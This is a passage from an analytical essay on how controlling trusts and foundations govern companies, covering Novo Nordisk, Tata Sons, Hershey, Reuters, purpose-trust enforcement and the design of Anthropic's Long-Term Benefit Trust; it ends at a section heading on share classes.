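The Danish research offers almost no direct evidence on bodies such as Bosch's Industrietreuhand, which has votes but practically no capital. Every foundation in Hansmann and Thomsen's 2018 sample owned some of its company's capital, and only 4% of the observations came from companies in which it owned a quarter or less. Those companies earned 4.6% on their assets. The highest return, 9.9%, was at companies in which the foundation owned between half and three-quarters of the capital.

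Some findings could still apply, because they depend on votes and on who sits on the boards. Members of a Danish foundation's board have no personal stake in the profits, and neither do trustees whose trust owns nothing. If the board members can stay attentive without a financial reward, the trustees may be able to as well. The trustees can also keep their distance from managers and elect directors who are willing to replace a chief executive.

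The findings on profit are harder to apply to trusts that receive no dividends. A foundation that lives on dividends has less to give away when its company does badly, so its board has a reason to care about profits even if its members gain nothing personally. A trust that receives no dividends lacks that reason. This may be an advantage if its purpose sometimes requires the company to earn less, but it also means the trust has no income at stake if the company declines.

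The findings on debt and survival may not apply to a trust without capital either. A foundation can leave its dividends in the company to help it through a bad period, and can keep the company independent by refusing to sell its shares. A trust without capital receives no dividends, and can stop a sale only through a veto or the directors it elected.

Dividends can also pay for an office, staff and advisers. A trust that receives no dividends needs other funding, and if the company provides it, the trustees depend on the people they are supposed to judge. More staff would not necessarily help. In the 2018 study, companies whose foundation had its own chief executive had a return on assets 2.8 percentage points lower, perhaps because someone who deals with the company full-time starts to share its managers' views.

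## When a controlling trust steps in: Novo Nordisk and Tata

A trust that can choose a company's directors seldom needs to use that power openly, but the trustees at Novo Nordisk and Tata Sons did. Novo Nordisk is the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In 2025 the foundation that controls it pushed for a new chief executive and then replaced most of the board. Tata Sons is the holding company of one of India's largest business groups, and charitable trusts own most of it. In 2016 its board removed a chairman who had fallen out with the head of those trusts. In 2026 the trusts' new head tried to stop another chairman from getting a third term, but the board overrode him.

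### How the foundation controls Novo Nordisk

In May 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation held 28% of the company's capital and 77% of its votes, through its investment company, Novo Holdings. The difference comes from two classes of shares. A shares make up about 24% of the capital but have 76% of the votes, based on the figures in Novo Nordisk's *Notice convening Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025), because each carries ten times the votes of a B share of the same face value. The foundation owns the A shares, which are not listed on a stock market, and some of the B shares, which anyone can buy.

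A simple majority elects a director, so the foundation can fill every seat that shareholders vote on, even if all other investors oppose its candidates. Employees elect four more directors.

For years the foundation had little reason to intervene. Under Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, who became chief executive in January 2017, the company's sales, profits and share price almost tripled, and in 2024 it became the most valuable company in Europe. Then it fell behind its American rival Eli Lilly. By May 2025 the shares had fallen by more than half since the middle of 2024, according to AP News' *CEO of Novo Nordisk, maker of weight loss drug Wegovy* (2025). Norway's sovereign wealth fund valued its 1.79% stake at $5.54 billion at the end of June, which implies that the whole company was worth about $310 billion and that investors had lost roughly a similar amount in a year.

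### The chief executive leaves

On 16 May 2025, a week after cutting its sales and profit forecasts, Novo Nordisk announced that Jørgensen would step down. Novo Nordisk (2025) called this a mutual agreement, but Mortensen (2026), a Danish journalist, writes in *Tidligere Novo-topchef løfter sløret* that the company fired him. According to the announcement, the foundation's board had started talks with the company's board about replacing him sooner than planned, and had asked for more seats.

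The company's chair, Helge Lund, said in the same announcement that the strategy was unchanged and that the board was confident in its business plans. Boards that are confident in their plans don't usually replace the chief executive carrying them out, so the foundation's wishes probably had a large influence on the decision.

From that day the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, attended the company's board meetings as an observer. He had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, immediately before Jørgensen. He said in a statement carried by Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* that the foundation wanted to be "closer to the discussions" in the boardroom. The two boards expected him to become a full director at the annual meeting in March 2026.

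Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August 2025. On 10 September he announced a restructuring that would cut about 9,000 jobs.

### The board leaves

On 21 October 2025 the company announced that Lund, his vice-chair and five other directors would leave. These seven were its only independent directors, meaning those without ties to the foundation or the company. Lund said in the announcement (Novo Nordisk, 2025) that the two boards had failed to agree. The company's board had offered to add new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation had the votes to get its way, the directors called a special shareholder meeting for 14 November and chose not to stand for re-election, so the foundation did not have to vote them out.

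The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) gave mild reasons in public: Doustdar needed a board with new skills and perspectives, and the market was moving too fast to wait until March. It fully supported him and his restructuring. It had also criticised the old board for being slow to recognise changes in the market and to respond to Eli Lilly, according to Parameter, a financial news site. The meeting notice added selling directly to consumers and knowledge of the American drug market to the list of skills the board should have, which suggests the foundation thought these were missing.

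The foundation proposed Sørensen as the new chair for two or three years, to support the restructuring and find his own successor. He would remain chair of the foundation.

Some large investors objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained on all five candidates, and the pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the changes, according to Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025) reported that the Norwegian fund gave no reason. Neither fund could affect the result, because the foundation would have won by 77% to 23% even if every other shareholder had voted against it.

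One candidate, Mikael Dolsten, a former head of research at Pfizer, withdrew before the vote, and the other four won. The company aims for at least half of its shareholder-elected directors to be independent. With Dolsten, three of the six would have been, but his withdrawal left two of five. One of those two, Cees de Jong, also chaired Novonesis, another company in the foundation's group. After the meeting, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Kasim Kutay would chair the research and development committee. Kutay runs Novo Holdings and spent most of his earlier career in investment banking.

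The changes continued in 2026. Sørensen and de Jong were on the ballot again at the annual meeting in March, according to Brewin Dolphin's *Form of Proxy*. In November the company named a new finance chief to replace Karsten Munk Knudsen, who had worked there for 27 years. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026), in *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, count Knudsen as the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025. Despite the fall in Novo Nordisk's shares, Jørgensen is to become chair of Lundbeck, a smaller Danish drug company that also has a foundation as its main owner, according to Jæger (2026), in *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*.

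### A late correction or an overreach?

The Novo Nordisk case suggests that trustees without money at stake won't necessarily neglect a company. Within about six months, and without a lawsuit, the foundation noticed that the company was in trouble, talked privately to its board, sent an observer, tried to negotiate and finally replaced the directors. In a company with scattered shareholders, an investor who wanted the same changes would have had to spend months persuading others to vote for them.

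But the foundation acted late, even though it was well informed. Kutay had been on the company's board since 2017. Sørensen had chaired the foundation since 2018, knew the business from the inside and could speak to Lund whenever he wanted. The foundation could have changed the board at the annual meeting in March 2025, when the shares had been falling for about nine months. The most likely explanation is that good results had made the foundation reluctant to interfere, and that it took a collapse in the share price to change its mind. A falling share price can reveal problems that investors care about, but if the company had been making money by neglecting the foundation's health objectives, the price might have gone up.

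Critics can point out that the old board had already done most of what the foundation wanted. It had replaced the chief executive and approved a restructuring that the foundation praised. According to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026), the outgoing directors defended their record at the November meeting by saying that the company's market value had doubled. The remaining dispute was over how many directors to change and how quickly, which Fortune (2025) also gives as the cause of the break. A shortage of American marketing experience better justifies adding two or three directors than losing all seven independent ones at once. If the board had been slow to see the threat from Eli Lilly, the foundation's own representative, who stayed on the board, had been slow too.

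The foundation had a strong case for changing the chief executive, who had led the company throughout its decline. It had a reasonable case for replacing the board, because a new chief executive with a drastic plan needs directors who believe in it. Its choice of its own chair to lead the company is the hardest to defend. It isn't clear from the results whether the foundation was right, because the eight departures are evidence of how much has changed at the top but not of whether the company is better run.

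### Tata's trusts and their special rights

Jamsetji Tata founded the Tata group in the nineteenth century, and two of his sons left much of their wealth to charity. The resulting trusts now own 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company of a group worth about $290 billion. The Mistry family's Shapoorji Pallonji Group is the next-largest shareholder, with about 18%.

Three of the company's rules, its articles of association, give the trusts more than an ordinary majority owner would have:

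- Article 104B lets them nominate a third of the directors for as long as they hold at least 40% of the shares.
- Article 118 provides for a committee to select a new chairman.
- Article 121 says that when the board decides something by majority, most of the trusts' nominees who are present must also vote in favour.

The last of these is a veto inside the boardroom. On a board of six, the trusts nominate two directors, and the other four cannot outvote those two if they vote together. The Scott Trust has a similar power to approve Guardian Media Group's plans, but its directors exercise it at their own meeting, while the Tata trusts depend on what their nominees do at the company's board meetings.

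### The removal of Cyrus Mistry

Ratan Tata chaired Tata Sons for 21 years and retired in December 2012. His successor was Cyrus Mistry, whose family owned the 18% stake. Ratan Tata continued to chair the main trusts, and the two men disagreed about how much say the trusts should have and what to do with some of the group's weaker businesses. Mistry wanted to shrink several that dated from Ratan Tata's time, including the European steel operations and the Nano, a very cheap car.

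On 24 October 2016 the board removed Mistry as chairman without warning him, under "any other business" on the agenda. Ratan Tata returned as interim chairman for about four months, until Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the head of the group's software company, took over in February 2017. Shareholders removed Mistry from the board that same month.

Mistry's family companies sued, arguing that the majority had oppressed them as minority shareholders. They alleged that the trustees had been running the company from outside, and that trust nominees had once left a board meeting to get Ratan Tata's instructions. In 2019 an appeal tribunal ordered the company to reinstate Mistry, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision on 26 March 2021. It held that removing a chairman is not in itself oppression, and it accepted the trusts' veto as legitimate. It also said that a director nominated by a charitable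 trust owes a duty to the trust and its beneficiaries as well as to the company.

The court decided only whether the removal was lawful, which leaves open whether it was wise. In Ratan Tata's favour, an owner of two-thirds of a company can hardly keep a chairman it no longer trusts, and the group grew under Mistry's replacement. But Tata was judging a successor who wanted to undo some of his decisions, and the lack of any warning makes the removal look more like a personal break than a considered review. Mistry may have been wrong about the businesses, but the way the board removed him prevented anyone from finding out.

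### The trustees fall out with one another

Ratan Tata died in October 2024, and the trustees chose his half-brother, Noel Tata, to succeed him as chairman of the trusts. In September 2025 four trustees refused to renew the nomination of Vijay Singh, one of the trusts' three representatives on the Tata Sons board. They complained that the nominees told them too little about what happened on the board. Noel Tata and another trustee, Venu Srinivasan, had supported Singh. The next month Noel Tata, Srinivasan and Singh declined to renew the term of Mehli Mistry, who was one of the four and a cousin of Cyrus.

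Singh's departure left only two nominees on the company's board, Noel Tata and Srinivasan. That was enough while they agreed, but Article 121 provides no obvious way to break a tie.

On 12 August 2026 Chandrasekaran emailed the board that he would not seek another term after 20 February 2027. The next day the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and five other trusts passed resolutions accepting his decision and asking for a committee to select his successor, according to *What Tata Trusts' suits in Bombay High Court say* (Joshi, 2026). At a board meeting on 17 September, Chandrasekaran said he had changed his mind. Four directors, including Srinivasan, voted to give him another five years, Noel Tata voted against, and Chandrasekaran abstained.

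The board voted four to one for the resolution, but the trusts' nominees split one to one. Harish Manwani, the director chairing that item, so used a casting vote, the extra vote a chair has when a board is evenly divided, to treat the resolution as passed. The trusts reply that a casting vote can break a tie on the board as a whole but cannot create a majority of their nominees. In a statement quoted in *Tata Trusts Readies For Court Fight* (Mookerji, 2026), they called the chairman's reading of the articles "untenable".

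At the same meeting, the board also voted four to one to list Tata Sons on the stock market, as India's central bank requires (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Tata Trusts says board vote to keep Chandrasekaran in the saddle*). Noel Tata wants to restructure the company so it can stay private.

The dispute then spread back into the trusts. Srinivasan asked the state's charity regulator for an inquiry. According to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026), he said the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust had issued a resolution on 16 September, the day before the board meeting, to stop him from taking part or voting. In November another of Noel Tata's half-brothers, Jimmy Tata, publicly supported Chandrasekaran and the listing, Business Today's *Jimmy Tata vs Noel Tata* (2026) reported.

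On 26 November two of the trusts sued Tata Sons and six of its directors, including Noel Tata, though they sought nothing from him. They asked the court to declare the reappointment void and, more urgently, to bar the chairman from using a casting vote if their nominees split again at the board meeting on 30 November, according to The Hitavada's *Tata Trusts' battle reaches HC doorstep* (2026). On 27 November the judge granted no immediate relief and let the meeting go ahead, but said its decisions would be subject to the outcome of the case. On 30 November the board approved a plan for the listing and rejected Noel Tata's alternative. Chandrasekaran used his casting vote in favour of the plan, The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons board approves listing plan; rejects Noel Tata's reorganisation proposal* (2026) reported. The board also agreed to look for ways to help the Shapoorji Pallonji Group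 turn its shares into cash, according to Rediff's *Tata Sons board backs listing, rejects Noel Tata's restructuring plan* (2026).

The next hearing is on 21 January 2027, 126 days after the disputed vote and a month before Chandrasekaran's new term begins.

### Why 66% was not enough

The trusts seem to have the better argument on the wording of Article 121, because one out of two is not a majority. The refusal of immediate relief is weak evidence of how the court will decide that question. If the trusts are right, the board disregarded a safeguard that the Supreme Court had accepted five years earlier, and Noel Tata is defending the owners' right to a say in who leads their company.

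The opposing view is that he is trying to block measures that four of his fellow directors support, including one that the company's regulator requires. One of those four is also a trustee. If a split between two nominees always blocks a decision, either of them can paralyse the board, and the trusts' founders probably would not have wanted a single trustee to have that much power.

An owner of 66% could normally elect new directors at a shareholder meeting instead of suing. The Novo Nordisk Foundation did this after its single board reached a decision. But several trusts hold the Tata stake, and their trustees disagree. Joshi (2026) reports in *No relief for Tata Trusts* that an order from the charity regulator has also stalled the trusts' attempt to appoint a joint representative for the annual meeting. The trusts own a far larger part of their company than the foundation does of Novo Nordisk,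 but they have been unable to use their votes to end the dispute.

The trusts also missed a chance to act earlier. In August, when Chandrasekaran said he was leaving, they asked for a selection committee but had no successor ready. By September the board could either choose a chairman it knew or wait for a search that had barely begun.

### How an overseer becomes a manager

Sørensen and Ratan Tata each led a company for well over a decade before moving to the body that controls it. Each then lost confidence in his successor and returned to chair the company.

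This is probably not a coincidence, because trustees who once ran the business are the first to see that something is wrong and the most confident that they know how to fix it. Trustees without that experience would have to rely on the directors' account and might hesitate longer. But former leaders also have their own record to defend and old colleagues to judge. Alan Rusbridger would have been in this position at the Scott Trust if he had not withdrawn.

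At Novo Nordisk the change came in small steps, each sensible. The foundation wanted better information, so its chair, Sørensen, became an observer on the company's board. An observer hears about plans before the board has settled them, and his silence can look like approval, particularly when he represents 77% of the votes. After five months, Sørensen knew enough to have firm views on how the board should change. The foundation then had to find a new chair for a company in difficulty within weeks, and he was the obvious candidate. As the company's chair, he also leads its committee on people and governance while it replaces much of its senior management.

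If the restructuring fails, the foundation's board will have to decide whether to replace the company's leaders again. Sørensen chairs that board too, so he would lead a review of his own work. Its other members could overrule him, but they have relied on him to tell them how the company is doing.

The foundation took some precautions. Sørensen's term is meant to be short, and he promised to attend to the interests of all shareholders. He also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings to Lars Green, Novo Holdings announced. These steps help a little, but the time limit is only an intention, and Green sits on the foundation's board, which Sørensen leads. It would have been safer for Sørensen to step down as the foundation's chair while he chaired the company. The Danish studies found the best results where the two boards had a small overlap, but they don't show whether one person can safely lead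 both, because they measured only how many people sat on both boards.

At Tata, whether the trusts oversee the company or manage it depends on how freely their nominees can vote. If the trusts can tell their nominees how to vote, the trustees in effect make the company's larger decisions without hearing the board's discussion or carrying a director's responsibility. Cyrus Mistry's side complained of this. If nominees may vote as they think best, the trusts' veto depends on the judgement of two people, and one of them can give it up, as Srinivasan did in September 2026. The Supreme Court took the view that nominees have duties to both the trust and the company, which leaves open what they should do when the two conflict.

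## Who can overrule or correct the trustees

The trustees at Tata are in court because several people with legal rights disagree. In most controlling trusts, by contrast, nobody has a right to complain. A purpose cannot sue as a beneficiary can, so the law has to make someone else responsible for holding the trustees to it. That person may care little about the purpose, or care more about something else.

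### Who can go to court

English courts refuse to enforce most non-charitable purpose trusts because of *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), which held that unless a trust is charitable, there must be somebody "in whose favour the Court can decree performance". The Astor family had put nearly all the shares of the Observer into a trust whose purposes included the independence of newspapers. In 1952 the court declared it void, partly under this rule, because nobody could enforce it, and partly because its purposes were too vague.

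The Scott Trust avoids this rule because it is now a company. But its only shareholders are some of its own directors, so readers who think it has betrayed its purpose can complain only to the trust itself.

American law started from the same rule. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, explain that the rule ensures somebody has a financial reason to watch the trustees. Delaware's statute drops the rule and relies on an enforcer instead. Anthropic's lawyers describe its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust under Delaware's common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. American judges traditionally let a willing trustee carry out the purpose of a trust that had no beneficiaries, but would not compel an unwilling one. With or without a statute, much therefore depends on whom the founder's document allows to sue, and the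 founder can choose an old friend over a vigilant outsider.

Oregon went further in 2019 by creating the stewardship trust, a purpose trust designed to own a business. *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* (Gary, 2025) describes the founders who might want one, such as an owner with no suitable heir who hopes to keep the jobs in town. Under the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 130.193* (2019), the trustee, the enforcer and the members of a stewardship committee must all be different people, and the trust can last forever. The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2598* (2019) gives the enforcer the same rights as a beneficiary. Separating the roles stops trustees from policing themselves, but an enforcer has no more money at stake than they do, and so no more financial reason to start an expensive lawsuit.

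If a trust's purpose is charitable, the state's attorney general enforces it in the United States. Most attorneys general assign few or no lawyers to charities. Klick and Sitkoff think this is because the post is usually elected and checking charities' annual reports wins no votes. An attorney general is likely to act only when a case gets into the news, and may then have an election in mind. Few other people can enforce the trust. In 2006, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that former pupils of the school funded by the Hershey chocolate fortune could not sue its trustees.

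Denmark has a permanent regulator that can examine industrial foundations without waiting for a scandal or an election. The foundations must also get official consent to change their charters. But the regulator cannot act against lax management, so it would have had little basis to make the Novo Nordisk Foundation intervene sooner or to stop the foundation's chair from taking over the company's board.

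### Hershey's trustees try to sell

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine set up a trust in 1909 for a school for orphans in Hershey, the Pennsylvania town he was building around his chocolate factory. In 1918 he gave the trust control of the company. By 2002 it had a little under a third of the shares and, because the company had two classes of stock, 77% of the votes. The trustee is a company whose shares belong to the trust, so its directors, who also oversee the school, in effect choose their own successors.

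More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares. In December 2001 the attorney general's office reportedly urged the trustees to spread the risk. The following July the Wall Street Journal revealed that they planned to sell the whole controlling stake.

Residents, workers and several former trustees campaigned to "Derail the Sale". The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor, and both he and his opponent came out against the plan. In August Fisher asked the local court to require its approval for any sale. He then asked it to stop the trustees from committing to a sale before it had ruled. Judge Warren Morgan granted that injunction on 4 September.

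The trustees could still collect bids. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion for Hershey, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion. On 17 September the trustees argued for ten hours, then voted ten to seven to reject every bid. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. An appeal court upheld the injunction the next day, but the trustees had already abandoned the sale.

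Within two months Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would leave, including the seven who had wanted to continue with the sale. All four new members came from central Pennsylvania.

### What the failed sale cost shareholders

Hershey's share price moved sharply at each stage.

| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The planned sale becomes public | $78.30 | +25.3% |
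| 4 September | The judge grants the injunction | $72.51 | −4.1% |
| 18 September | Markets react to the trustees' rejection of all bids | $65.00 | −11.9% |

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to measure how much of this was due to the sale. An event study compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return expected without that news. They used the 100 trading days before the announcement to estimate how Hershey's shares normally moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They then calculated Hershey's expected return on 25 July from the index's movement that day. Subtracting this from the actual return left an "abnormal return" of 25.5%.

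They also checked whether something else could explain the jump. Shares in rival chocolate and food companies did not rise in the same way. A comparison with 600 randomly chosen days showed that Hershey's ordinary fluctuations would almost never produce a rise that large, or a fall like the one on 18 September. In that test, the smaller fall on the day of the injunction could have been chance.

Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including $850 million belonging to the trust. They overstated both figures by applying the 25.5% rise to the company's value after the rise, $10.7 billion, instead of its value before, about $8.5 billion. The correct base gives a loss of roughly $2.2 billion, including a little under $700 million for the trust.

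That is still a lot of money for a school with about 1,700 pupils. Klick and Sitkoff blame the trustees' weak oversight. The trustees held 77% of the votes, so they could have made Hershey's managers do what investors expected a buyer to do, and the shares would already have been worth more.

Investors may also have expected a buyer to overpay, as Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge. Part of the shareholders' gain might also have been a loss to workers. Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey, testified that a buyer would cut duplicated jobs and close less efficient plants, probably starting with the main factory in Hershey. The estimate includes shareholders' gains from such savings but not the losses to employees and the town. It is therefore good evidence of what the trust gave up, but weaker evidence for Klick and Sitkoff's claim that society as a whole was worse off.

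### The school or the town?

The trustees argued that they owed their duty to the school alone. The trust deed named no other beneficiary and gave them full power over investments, and relying on one company exposed the school to a risk it could easily avoid. Fisher's lawyers conceded that diversifying was desirable but saw no need to do it within weeks. They argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public.

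Morgan agreed that the attorney general could ask whether a sale would harm the public, even if the deed allowed it. His opinion, attached to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), also drew on the founder's wishes. From 1918 until he died in 1945, Hershey had kept the company's controlling stake within the trust, and he had placed the school, the factory and the trustee in one small town. The school also did not need the money, since its own officers had told the court in 1999 that the trust had more income than the school could use.

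Judge Pellegrini, who dissented on appeal, thought Fisher was behaving like a co-trustee. In his view, the attorney general could challenge a sale only after the trustees had agreed its terms, and only for violating the trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* makes a similar complaint on behalf of donors, adding that Milton Hershey considered selling the company more than once. In *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, Kurie (2025), an anthropologist who grew up in Hershey, is more sympathetic to the intervention. Kurie writes that many residents thought a small, insular group of trustees was serving its own interests, and that a sale to Wrigley would almost certainly have meant relocation or job cuts.

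A short delay was defensible, because nobody could have undone a completed sale and the judge had real questions to answer about the founder's intentions. But Fisher's case was mainly about jobs, which were not the trust's purpose. In television advertisements during his unsuccessful campaign for governor, he claimed to have saved more than 6,000 jobs. An enforcer concerned mainly with needy children might have asked why such a rich trust taught so few. According to a biography of Hershey that Klick and Sitkoff quote, the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963.

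In November 2002 Pennsylvania changed its law to make another attempt to sell Hershey much harder. If a charity controls a listed company that its founder gave it, the trustees must now tell the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary, for example to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss to the trust. Hershey's deed contained no such restriction. The trust still had about 80% of the votes in late 2025. Its control has not guaranteed jobs, since the company announced layoffs in 2007.

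### The Reuters founders share

The Reuters trustees set aside a rule they were supposed to protect. The news agency adopted a set of Trust Principles in 1941, while newspapers owned it. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, its owners created a single £1 founders share and gave it to the new Reuters Founders Share Company. The directors of that company, known as the Reuters trustees, had to use the share to uphold the principles. The first principle said that Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". Others required integrity, independence, freedom from bias and reliable news.

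The trustees' main power was to stop anybody from holding more than 15% of the shares. *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters correspondent, describes an early use of it. The interviewee was Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister who became the trustees' chairman in 2013 and had heard the story from his predecessor. Around the time of the flotation, Rupert Murdoch's stake passed 15%. The trustees told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold. The story shows how such a power should work, because the threat was specific and the trustees could carry it out without persuading anybody.

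In May 2007 the Canadian company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. The family of Roy Thomson, who had bought The Times in 1966, controlled the company through a holding company, Woodbridge. According to Thomson Reuters (2007), Woodbridge would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. The trustees supported the deal. Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) reported that unions in Britain and North America accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses" through its principles.

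Thomson Reuters' *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2008) lets the trustees name anyone an "Approved Person" at their sole discretion, and the limit does not stop that person from buying shares. The deed also states that the merger and the approved shareholdings comply with the Trust Principles, including the old version. The trustees never formally admitted to breaking the first principle, because the deed they signed repeated it and stated that majority control by one family was consistent with it.

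Ellemann-Jensen defended the decision by citing the last principle, which requires Reuters to spare no effort to keep its leading position in news and information. He said Reuters no longer had the money to do so. French Impressionist paintings hung in its Fleet Street headquarters at his first meeting as a trustee, in 2001. The paintings were gone by his second meeting, and the building was gone by his third.

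This is a serious argument, because an independent agency that cannot afford reporters is of little use, but it is difficult to test. Thomson was willing to pay £8.7 billion for Reuters, so the company clearly had value. The trustees had to judge for themselves whether it could have survived alone or found a buyer that would accept a smaller stake, and no enforcer had the job of arguing the opposing case.

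### What the Reuters trustees kept

The trustees gave up the protection against a controlling owner but got several things in return. The principles now covered the whole merged group, not just Reuters. Woodbridge undertook to support the principles (Thomson Reuters, 2008). According to the merger terms published by Finextra, the company would brief the trustees regularly and consult their chairman before appointing or removing the editor-in-chief. The 15% limit still applied to everyone else, and Ellemann-Jensen said the trustees could step in again if Woodbridge's stake fell below 35%.

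Most of these protections guard against a future buyer. If the threat is Woodbridge itself, the trustees have only a promise and a right to be heard. A majority shareholder can elect the directors, who can consult the trustees' chairman about an editor and then ignore the advice.

Thomson Reuters at first had two parent companies, each with its own founders share. In 2009 it combined them, leaving only one founders share. The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) reported that the trustees had indicated their support. The editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, assured a worried predecessor that the remaining share was enough. In *Thomson Reuters' share structure*, he added that the trustees took a "vigorous and active interest" in editorial matters.

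By 2014 the trustees were meeting twice a year, and their chairman saw the company's senior executives three or four times. They received a selection of articles once or twice a month. Ellemann-Jensen explained in The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) that they did not investigate complaints but tried to make sure that people throughout the company knew the principles. According to the company's website, they had to ensure compliance "to the extent possible". He admitted that the phrase was there to protect them, but thought it realistic in a company with 60,000 employees.

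Breakingviews, the group's commentary service, publishes opinions under a brand that is meant to be free from bias. Ellemann-Jensen said the trustees had discussed from the beginning whether commentary was compatible with that standard, and had reached no conclusion. He did not think the problem was serious enough to need a solution. He was much firmer about a sale of the news business, which he would recommend blocking.

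Newspaper associations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand appoint some members of the committee that nominates new Reuters trustees, so the trustees do not fully control their own succession. Many such bodies lack this safeguard. But the associations can only influence who joins, and cannot overrule a decision like the one in 2007.

### How a trust loses its power

The most obvious way to overrule the trustees is to amend the trust's governing documents. The Scott Trust's constitution rules out any change to its core purpose, whereas under the original design of Anthropic's trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Amendments at least leave a record, and several people usually have to approve them.

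A waiver is easier because the trustees can grant one themselves without changing the written rule, but it weakens the rule for next time. When a young journalist in Beijing asked Ellemann-Jensen how staff could be sure that trustees who had broken the principle once would not break it again, he called it a "damned good question".

Courts and regulators can also take power away from trustees, sometimes just by causing delay. The injunction against Hershey's trustees lasted only six weeks, but the sale collapsed in the first two. The charity regulator's order at Tata has also caused delay, without taking away any of the trusts' shares.

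People can gain control of a trust by taking over the seats on its board, without changing its rules. After 2002 Hershey's trust had the same powers as before, apart from the new restrictions on selling, but many of its trustees were different. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a more disputed example. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, several directors resigned and Altman returned. Two years later, Kurie noted, the same small group sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The nonprofit's directors could still dismiss the company's directors, but they would have been dismissing themselves.

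Disuse is the hardest to detect, because a trust that never acts looks much the same whether its company is behaving well or its trustees have stopped paying attention. When The Baron asked whether the founders share would be enforceable in Canada or the United States, Ellemann-Jensen said he was sure somebody had dealt with that, and that if necessary the trustees would "find a way" to use their powers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation kept its power through years of disuse, but it had a majority of the votes. The Reuters trustees had a share that was of little use against the owner they had approved.

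## What Anthropic's trustees may and may not do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), like the Reuters trustees, holds a single share in a company it does not otherwise own. The Reuters trustees can use their share only to block things, whereas Anthropic's trustees use theirs to elect directors, four out of seven since February 2026. They have no general vote on other shareholder matters, and the company's founders control the election of the other three directors. The board and the employees can also jointly refuse one of the trust's four choices.

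Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its stock market flotation, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The trust kept its board majority, but the flotation gave the founders and employees new powers.

### The design of 2023

In 2021 Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its first investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to look for weaknesses in the plan. The trust replaced the committee in 2023, when Anthropic created Class T shares at the end of a funding round.

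Anthropic explained that year that a company's customers and suppliers can bargain over prices and terms, but the general public cannot, even if the company's products endanger it. Anthropic expected AI to affect the public on an unusual scale, from economic disruption to threats to national security. As a public benefit corporation, it could lawfully consider those effects, but only shareholders could dismiss a director who ignored them. The trust added what Anthropic called "a different kind of stockholder", one with no financial interest in the company.

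The trust's power grew in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. It had to gain the right to elect a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic chose this approach because it thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. The board later grew to seven directors. The trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus.

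The trust has the same purpose as the company. The trustees must see that Anthropic balances three things: its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They have no duty to put safety above everything else, and a trustee who disregarded the shareholders entirely would arguably neglect the trust's purpose. The Scott Trust's directors have a simpler task, because their core purpose names one newspaper and doesn't mention investors.

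The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms, though one seat was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new members since. Under the original agreement, they had to consult the company's directors and chief executive first. Under the terms in the final prospectus, according to Zinner, a majority of the trustees appoints new ones after giving advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, and a trustee's term can be renewed any number of times. If notice has replaced consultation, the trustees have gained a little freedom. Because terms are short, the trustees can decline each year to renew a colleague's term without accusing that person of anything. They could use this to remove someone who neglects the job or someone who is merely inconvenient to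 the others.

An additional trustee, a trust company in Delaware, has no part in these choices. Morley and colleagues explain that it holds narrow administrative powers so that Delaware's law and courts apply.

### Five classes of shares

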